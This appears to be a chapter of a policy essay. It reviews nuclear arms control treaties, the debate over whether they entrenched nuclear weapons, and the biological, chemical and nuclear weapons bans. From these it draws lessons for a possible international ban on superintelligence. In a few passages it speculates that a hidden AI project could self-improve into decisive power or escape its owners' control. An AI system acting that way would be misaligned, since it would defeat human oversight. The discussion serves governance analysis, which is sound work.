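| START | 1994–2009 | 1,600 launchers and bombers, and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules | It expired |
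| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads | It expired |

Because a missile's nose cone hides how many warheads it carries, SALT II counted every missile of a given type as if it carried the largest number of warheads tested on that type. Flight tests were hard to hide, so this number was easier to check than the number each missile actually carried.

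The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a class of missiles. Perkovich recounts that in 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose reducing these missiles to zero. The administration needed to look interested in arms control so that Congress would fund new weapons. Six years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, unexpectedly agreed. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories.

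START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, brought the first large cuts in long-range weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up soon after the signing, it left these weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. A protocol to START bound all four countries, and by the end of 1996 the other three had sent their warheads to Russia.

Some of the biggest cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Gorbachev responded with similar promises. These pledges worked much like the unsigned testing moratorium of 1960. They were much harder to check than START, and outsiders have argued ever since about how fully Russia carried out its side.

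In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the most dangerous weapons in the worked example. The treaty never came into force. Russia had made it conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

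American defences against long-range missiles have remained small since then, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. But Russia and China have to plan for what the system might become. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile in October 2025 and said it flew 14,000 kilometres. Putin has presented such weapons as an answer to American defences, and Perkovich thinks fear of an American first strike is one reason for China's build-up. It's hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, but the events of 2002 fit Johnson's warning quite well.

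New START, signed in 2010, counted deployed warheads directly. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year and check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

The world's stockpile peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it was down to 12,187 in January 2026. It is still falling only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 over the previous year, to 9,745. Part of that increase came from a new estimate of Russian forces, so it may overstate how much arsenals grew.

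### The promise in Article VI

The nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament as well as limits on their weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI committed the members "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) lists 191 members.

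Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to negotiate on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion wasn't binding. Countries without nuclear weapons had already given up much of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty was due for renewal and they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date.

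The United States and Russia have made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War, but Perkovich notes that they are the only nuclear-armed countries that have ever negotiated limits on their own weapons. Frustration with this record was one of the main reasons other countries negotiated a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. Perkovich also notes that the number of deployed weapons has not fallen since 2018.

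The members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. Their conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The immediate obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

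But the document would have promised little on disarmament even if everyone had accepted it. The five nuclear powers couldn't agree on how to negotiate with one another, yet they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final version called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks, but didn't ask the five powers to resume those talks urgently. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also gives the five powers' resistance as a reason for the conference's failure, alongside the war in Iran.

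### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

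Those talks had made little visible progress by the autumn. Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов* that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused the Americans in July of wanting a free hand. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Russia had obvious reasons to blame Washington, but Kimball (2026) makes a similar criticism from the United States in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, saying that the Trump administration promised a new era of arms control and then failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China.

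China hasn't shown much interest either. At the NPT conference, its delegate said that the American proposal for talks among several nuclear powers was an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, far fewer than Russia or the United States, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already had more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either of them. China hasn't filled all its launchers, so it could expand its arsenal quickly.

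The United States could expand quickly too. Its land-based missiles carry one warhead each but have room for three. *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (defence-industry.eu) lists the options as putting more warheads on existing launchers, reactivating empty ones, and building more short-range weapons. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the administration would be right to load more warheads. Doing so would move the American force some way from the left-hand column of the worked example towards the right.

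The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), however, describes a Pentagon strategy review that may put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces, which has been one of the main reasons for building more weapons. Elbridge Colby, the official leading the review, said that nobody could "absolutely dominate" now that both the United States and China had nuclear weapons. But the review would also give the president more options for using small numbers of nuclear weapons in a regional war, so it might slow the arms race while making nuclear use more likely.

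The countries have also lost information. Under New START, each side regularly told the other how many weapons it had deployed, and outsiders could check their own figures against published totals. Kristensen and Korda now have to rely on estimates, which are still fairly good. In March 2026 an American commander put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, close to their figure of about 4,400. But the gap could widen as the treaty data go out of date, which would bring back the pressure to build for the worst case.

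On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. In their declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), they said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, was unimpressed because Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence 41 years earlier. Reagan and Gorbachev, however, followed it with the INF Treaty.

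### Did arms control make the weapons permanent?

Many supporters of abolition doubted arms control long before it broke down. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a nuclear war might end human life, and that deterrence tries to prevent this by threatening to cause it. Arms control agreements that limit the number of warheads leave this threat in place.

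Scholars such as Nick Ritchie, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas have developed this into a broader argument that arms control entrenches the nuclear order. Ritchie calls that order hegemonic because it makes it seem natural and responsible for a few countries to keep weapons that others may not have. Under the ABM Treaty, for example, the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other. This made mutual deterrence seem like a shared achievement, so people who called for abolition appeared to threaten stability.

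Egeland emphasises that if governments present each disarmament agreement as a step towards abolition, they can answer critics by pointing to the last step or promising the next one, without ever saying when abolition will happen. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has committed its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations since 1970, shows how long this can continue.

Winning support for the treaties at home also cost money. Perkovich, who supports arms control, provides some of the best evidence for this part of the charge. American presidents usually need military leaders and two-thirds of the Senate to support a treaty, and they often win that support by paying for weapons the treaty doesn't limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using the SALT talks to push Congress into spending more on arms. The defence secretary had made his support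 for the agreements conditional on money for a new submarine and a new bomber. In 2010, while trying to get New START through the Senate, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the factories and laboratories that maintain American warheads.

Governments sometimes start building a weapon so that they can trade it away in negotiations. Perkovich notes that if the negotiations fail, the governments are left with a larger arsenal than they needed. Even if they succeed, the companies and officials who depend on the weapon may save it.

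Pelopidas argues that the world avoided nuclear war during several crises partly through luck, which is easy to mistake for good management. If he is right, the long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it seems. He and Egeland have also warned that efforts to reduce nuclear risks can make people too confident that governments have the weapons under control.

Even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up if the danger is managed indefinitely rather than until somebody can remove it. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war over a century would be about 63 per cent. If arms control halved the yearly chance, the chance over a century would still be about 39 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

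### What the treaties bought

Defenders of arms control can accept much of this and still think the treaties were worth having. They usually begin with the reductions. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads in 1986, and Russia has roughly a tenth as many, so they argue that arms control did more than preserve arsenals.

It is less clear how much credit the treaties deserve for this. Most of the cuts came after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and the Cold War had begun to end. Critics used to joke that countries can get arms control only when they no longer need it. Perkovich thinks that better political relations make restraint easier, but that restraint can also improve relations. The INF Treaty seems to support this. Gorbachev's willingness to compromise made it possible, and the inspections then gave suspicious officials on both sides reasons to believe the other was keeping its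 word.

The treaties also gave leaders something to build on when politics improved. Negotiators in 1991 had two decades of experience with definitions, counting rules and data exchanges. Persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons on their territory would have been harder without START. Perle hadn't expected the Soviets to accept his proposal for zero missiles, but it was available when a leader wanted it. Perhaps the two sides would have improvised reductions without the treaties, as they did with short-range weapons in 1991, but START's inspections made its reductions much easier to confirm.

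The charge that arms control displaced abolition also depends on whether abolition was ever a real possibility. The most likely opportunity was the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that Reagan confine research on space-based missile defences to the laboratory for ten years, in line with a strict reading of the ABM Treaty. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

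Both camps can find support in this episode. The immediate obstacle was an arms control rule, and many Western officials were horrified that Reagan had come so close to giving up deterrence. Their reaction shows the sort of attachment that Ritchie and Egeland describe. But Gorbachev defended the ABM Treaty because he was being asked to give up his missiles while the United States prepared to build a shield, and he would have had reason to worry about that without any treaty. Even if the two men had agreed, they would have needed support at home and some way to bring in the other nuclear powers.

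Schell recognised that abolition would need its own kind of stability. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that countries dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks, so that any country that cheated would soon face rebuilt arsenals. He would also have allowed missile defences, since defences too weak to stop thousands of warheads might stop the few that a cheater could hide. The defences that the ABM Treaty restricted could therefore have been helpful once arsenals were close to zero.

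Schelling criticised this kind of arrangement in 2009. He thought countries would plan to rebuild their weapons as fast as possible and to attack their rivals' facilities first. In a crisis, each might start rebuilding because it feared the others already had. This is a serious problem for Schell's proposal, though it's not obviously worse than a world with about 2,000 warheads on high alert. A race to rebuild would take weeks, and leaders could use some of that time to talk.

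### The complaint from the other side

Advocates of stronger deterrence complain that arms control restrained the United States while its rivals kept building. Trachtenberg (2025) makes this case in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that American negotiators assume everyone wants stability, but that Russia and China want to replace the existing order and their weapons help them do so. He thinks the ABM Treaty was a mistake because it left Americans undefended against a growing Soviet threat. He also rejects the idea that American restraint leads others to hold back. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, made the same point in 1979 when he said that the Soviets built weapons whether the Americans built or cut.

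Perkovich agrees that the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and that Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. He says Russia has also violated the agreements on biological and chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union eventually corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation, so American complaints had some effect. Perkovich also observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to leave them. The United States left the ABM Treaty, for example, while Russia was complying with it.

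The claim that only one side accepted limits doesn't fit the record of reductions. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, and Russia made very large cuts in its long-range forces under START. The Soviet build-up of the 1970s is better evidence for Trachtenberg's view, but much of it consisted of adding warheads to missiles, which SALT I allowed and the United States had done first.

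He has a stronger case on China, which has never accepted a limit on its arsenal. If the United States and Russia returned to the New START limits, China could keep building towards them. American planners worry that they would then have to deter two large nuclear powers with a force designed for one.

Agreeing on limits among three countries is a problem that Cold War treaties never had to solve. Two countries can settle on equal numbers, but if each of three countries insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, only zero would satisfy them all. In practice only the United States asks for something like this, because it wants to be able to deter Russia and China together. Perkovich doubts that Russia or China would accept it, and says that people who want a larger American force have no plausible plan to stop the two countries from responding.

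### Three kinds of competition

In a 2025 book for the Carnegie Endowment, Perkovich, Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida compare three options for countries that will remain rivals. In disarmed competition, the rivals abolish nuclear weapons and compete by other means. In stabilised competition, they keep the weapons for deterrence but accept restraints. In unstabilised competition, they rely on deterrence without those restraints. The book's main argument is that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons.

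The world in late 2026 is closest to unstabilised competition. In an earlier essay, Perkovich explains how such competition could go wrong even if nobody wants a nuclear war. Each country prepares to win at every level of a conflict, hoping to persuade the others to back down early. But when all of them do this, they get an arms race and more dangerous crises.

Returning to stabilised competition would be difficult, partly because there are now three main rivals. Many new missiles can also carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which makes them hard to count, and countries can't reliably verify limits on cyber weapons that might disable an enemy's command system. Perkovich would begin with politics. For example, the United States could say openly that it accepts mutual vulnerability with China, and offer to trade limits on missile defences for limits on missiles with ranges above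 500 kilometres. China's response would show whether it was interested in restraint.

Disarmed competition would require much more trust in inspections and some answer to Schelling's fear of a race to rebuild. Stabilised competition does not necessarily lead to disarmed competition, as 56 years of Article VI have shown. Countries that feel safe enough with a few thousand warheads may see little reason to reduce them further.

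But recent events also count against the simplest version of the entrenchment charge. If arms control had been the main obstacle to abolition, its collapse should have made abolition more likely. Instead, the nuclear powers are adding or preparing to add warheads, and at the NPT conference they cut back even their promises to disarm. Critics can reply that 50 years of treaties had already strengthened the laboratories, military plans and beliefs that now keep the weapons in place. That may be partly true, but the weapons had powerful supporters before 1972, and rivalry between nuclear-armed countries has since given those supporters plenty of arguments for keeping them.

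## Treaties that ban weapons: biological, chemical and nuclear

Critics who blame arms control for making nuclear weapons permanent usually want a ban instead. Governments have written treaties banning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with very different results. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them.

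| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 | 2021 |
| What it forbids | Developing, making, keeping or transferring germs and toxins as weapons | The same for toxic chemicals, and using them as weapons | Developing, testing, making, keeping, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons |
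| Members | 189 | 193 | 75, and 26 more countries have signed |
| Countries with the weapons | The Soviet Union joined and cheated; the United States had already given its weapons up | The United States and Russia joined and destroyed their declared stocks | None of the nine has joined |
| Checks | No inspections | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand | Existing nuclear inspections for current members; no agreed method yet for a member with weapons to give up |

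### Bans on use

The first known arms control agreement dates from 1139, according to *Disarmament in History and at Present*, a history from the Russian foreign policy institute RIAC. A church council in Rome banned the use of crossbows, except against Muslims. Christian armies soon ignored the ban and kept using crossbows against one another for about 400 years.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, did much better. RIAC notes that countries mostly observed it even in the Second World War, though Japan used gas and germs in China. But the protocol let countries keep making these weapons, and many governments reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. Each side in Europe therefore had gas and expected the other to retaliate with it if attacked with gas. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint generally survives a war this way, because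 armies in battle fear reprisals more than international disapproval.

The protocol was therefore closer to Schelling's arms control than to disarmament. A ban on possession is harder to sustain, because a country that destroys its stock can no longer retaliate in kind. It needs either another way to deter cheating or good reason to believe that nobody is cheating.

### Germs, and a ban without inspectors

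In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. American officials thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. The officials also worried that further American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention less than three years later.

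A germ used in a weapon may also be one that doctors study, so a list of forbidden germs would have obstructed medicine. Scientific advances would also soon have made the list out of date. The convention instead uses a general-purpose criterion, which judges an agent by what its owner means to do with it. Members may not make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a factory that ferments tonnes of it is breaking the treaty because no vaccine programme needs that much. The rule also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972.

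The disadvantage is that an inspector can't tell what a biological sample is for by examining it. The consultants of 1946 had the same problem with uranium and proposed international ownership as a way around it. The drafters of the biological convention left inspections out. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never carried one out. Russia asked for one in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

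The Soviet Union began cheating before the convention came into force. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible for years.

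Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia kept the visitors out of its military laboratories and the visits soon stopped. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

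Several Soviet officials later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the United States had no good way to convince them. A ban without inspections fails honest members as well as suspicious ones, because the honest members can't prove that they are complying.

This is probably the most worrying precedent for a ban on superintelligence. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, violated it on an enormous scale and kept the violation secret for more than 15 years. But its lead in germ weapons never gave it much power over the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Schelling feared that a small amount of cheating would be decisive in a disarmed world. That didn't happen here because the treaty banned only one kind of weapon. An AI ban might not have that protection, because a cheater's superintelligence might be able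 to defeat its rivals' other defences.

Secrecy also made the Soviet weapons less useful, because a government that denies having a weapon can't openly threaten anyone with it. The ban therefore somewhat reduced what the Soviet Union gained by cheating. A ban on superintelligence might not have the same effect, because a superintelligence might be useful to its owner without any public threat.

From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. Inspection is technically difficult because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a country that destroys its stock can start again from a single vial. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological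 threats, notes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

Members are now trying again in a working group. They gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 (United Nations, 2024). Disputes over procedure kept it from adopting a final report that year, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By September 2026, the group had five negotiating days left before it was due to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to give scientific advice, but they still disagreed about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and expertise. The United States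 has also asked other countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help monitor the convention.

SIPRI considers the norm against biological weapons strong and the institutions behind it weak, which seems right. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 members, and no government now claims a right to have these weapons. But no government claimed that right in 1980 either, when the Soviet programme was growing.

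### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same general-purpose criterion, but it also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals.

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, with looser rules for those whose peaceful uses are more important. Schedule 1 contains poisons with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used to make inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene,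 which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

In routine inspections, OPCW staff compare a member's declarations with what they find. They watched the destruction of declared weapons continuously. Before the pandemic, they also inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. If they had picked sites at random, each would have had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year and a 39 per cent chance over ten years. But they visit riskier plants more often, so a plant making ordinary chemicals can go a long time without an inspection.

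Challenge inspections are supposed to catch weapons that a member hasn't declared. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country can't refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused country can cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let them into the site.

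On paper, this is one of the most intrusive powers in any arms treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A cheater would also have several days to remove the evidence.

The convention's greatest success was with the weapons that members declared. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, including about 40,000 tonnes in Russia and nearly 28,000 in the United States. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, because destroying old shells and rockets safely was slow and expensive, and people living near the American depots objected to incinerators. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023.

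The treaty was only partly responsible for this success. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stockpiles. Their militaries could do without gas, which is least effective against soldiers with masks and protective suits. But governments can reverse political decisions, and the inspections gave each country reason to believe that the other was carrying out what it had agreed to do.

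### Syria and the poisonings

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people, though other estimates were lower. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia brokered a deal in which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 other countries had shipped them out for destruction, despite the civil war.

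It was also incomplete. Syrian forces began dropping barrels of chlorine from helicopters in 2014. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed around 90 people, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let in inspectors, who estimated that more than 100 places might be linked to the chemical programme, far more than Assad had declared.

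Chlorine isn't on any of the convention's three schedules because countries need it to disinfect drinking water. Using it as a weapon still violates the convention under the general-purpose criterion. But inspectors couldn't have prevented the attacks in Syria by controlling the supply of chlorine, so the ban depended on punishing its use, and Russia protected Assad on the Security Council.

Russia was the next serious problem. Somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came across the discarded poison, died that July. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military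 intelligence. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia has denied responsibility for both poisonings.

In 2019, members made the first change to the schedules by adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. The OPCW has found a riot-control gas in samples that Ukraine collected from its trenches. The convention forbids using such gas as a method of warfare.

These violations were terrible for the victims, but they were small compared with the arsenals of 1990. An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, while an army needs many tonnes, along with factories, shells and trained soldiers. The convention has done well at removing large quantities but poorly at preventing small ones. How reassuring that is for AI depends on how much capability a cheater could get from a small hidden project. An AI system capable of recursive self-improvement might grow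 from a small project into something like an arsenal, which a hidden gram of Novichok can't do.

### Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear powers

The biological and chemical conventions included the main possessors of those weapons from the start, but the campaigners behind the nuclear ban decided not to wait for the nuclear-armed countries. By about 2010 many non-nuclear countries had lost patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament. They borrowed a strategy from the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which other countries had negotiated without the United States, Russia or China. They planned to make nuclear weapons illegal and shameful first, and to persuade the countries that had them afterwards.

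Stigma is supposed to work in several ways. Banks and pension funds may stop investing in companies that make the weapons. Allies of a nuclear power may become reluctant to host its bombs. Voters and officials in the nuclear countries may gradually begin to see the weapons as a disgrace, as most people now see poison gas. The campaigners also wanted to change who speaks with authority on nuclear weapons, so they gave survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests a central role in the negotiations.

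In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Kawasaki, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, 2026). By the end of November 2026 it had 75 members and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The countries outside the treaty include all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

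A nuclear-armed country could destroy its weapons before joining and then prove that it had done so, or it could join first and destroy them on an agreed timetable. The treaty leaves the choice of inspectors for later, and Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner for the ban, says that members are still discussing which institutions and technologies they would use. The treaty's inspection rules are much less detailed than the chemical convention's, but members had little reason to design inspections for countries that were refusing to take part.

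The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) says they put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it.

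Supporters argue that the treaty has already changed what governments are willing to say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats as unacceptable. Five months later the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed countries, declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Supporters also point to financial institutions that have stopped investing in nuclear weapons companies. And the treaty gives opponents of nuclear weapons a reply to governments that present themselves as responsible owners of these weapons. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), told the conference that there is "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability".

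Opponents reply that nobody has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. Nearly all its members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so joining changed little for them. Russia's threats over Ukraine probably did more to prompt the G20 statement than the treaty did, and Russia made further nuclear threats after agreeing to that statement. Opponents also worry that stigma works unevenly, because campaigners can put pressure on the British or French government much more easily than on the governments of Russia, China or North Korea.

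In September 2026 a committee of Spain's parliament voted on a motion to move towards joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which could have made Spain the first NATO country in the treaty. ICAN's *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW on Tuesday* predicted that the government would support the motion and said that all the conditions were in place. But the governing Socialists abstained and the motion failed. Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026) reports that they said they shared the goal of disarmament but wanted to move together with Spain's NATO allies. The ban had become respectable enough for a NATO country's parliament to consider, but the alliance still mattered more to the governing party.

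Stigma against a weapon may influence even countries outside the treaty that bans it. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but its forces almost stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared Russia. If a serious threat can undo the stigma against landmines, it will be very hard to maintain a stigma against weapons that governments think they need to survive. The nuclear ban may still change what people regard as normal over several decades, but so far it has had almost no visible effect on nuclear arsenals.

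### When bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth compare the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who have studied why some limits on weapons succeed. Both think a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor. Watts adds that powerful countries often try to restrain weapons that could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed. Scharre and Lamberth say governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and they warn against concluding that only useless weapons can be banned.

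The three treaties mostly support this view. American leaders gave up biological weapons when they thought they could do without them, and no nuclear power thinks that about its warheads. But a weapon's military value depends on who is fighting. Gas was of little use to the American army but quite useful to Assad, whose opponents had few masks. The Soviet Union also valued biological weapons much more than the United States did.

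Countries that possess a weapon join a ban partly because the weapon has little military value, so some of the apparent benefit of their membership may come from interest they had already lost. Their membership still matters, because the OPCW could watch Russia and the United States destroy their chemical weapons only once both had accepted its inspectors, whereas members of the nuclear ban have no weapons to destroy. But membership is not enough, since the Soviet Union violated the biological convention despite being one of its three depositaries.

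Easily detected production does not guarantee that a ban will remove weapons. Nuclear weapons production is probably the easiest of the three to detect, because it requires enriched uranium or plutonium and large plants to make them, yet the nuclear ban has removed the fewest weapons. Detection doesn't make countries want a ban, but it can make a great difference by reassuring those that already do, as the contrast between the chemical and biological conventions suggests.

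The chemical convention also shows that weapons are harder to ban when the same materials have peaceful uses. It can restrict sarin tightly because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for it, but it has to leave chlorine on the market. After 2013, Syrian forces used chlorine much more often than sarin.

Frontier AI is a worse candidate for a ban than chemical weapons on several of these points. Governments expect it to be enormously valuable, and Scharre and Lamberth think its many civilian uses make a ban on all military AI infeasible. Superintelligence might be easier to ban if governments believed that nobody could control it. Biological weapons lost some of their appeal because an epidemic could spread back to the attacker's own troops, and a system that might harm its owner would have a similar drawback. But a ban would also need something like Schedule 1, a class of systems that inspectors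 can recognise and that hardly anyone needs for peaceful work. Many developers want superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases and make them rich, so its peaceful uses would be much harder to give up than those of sarin.

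## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

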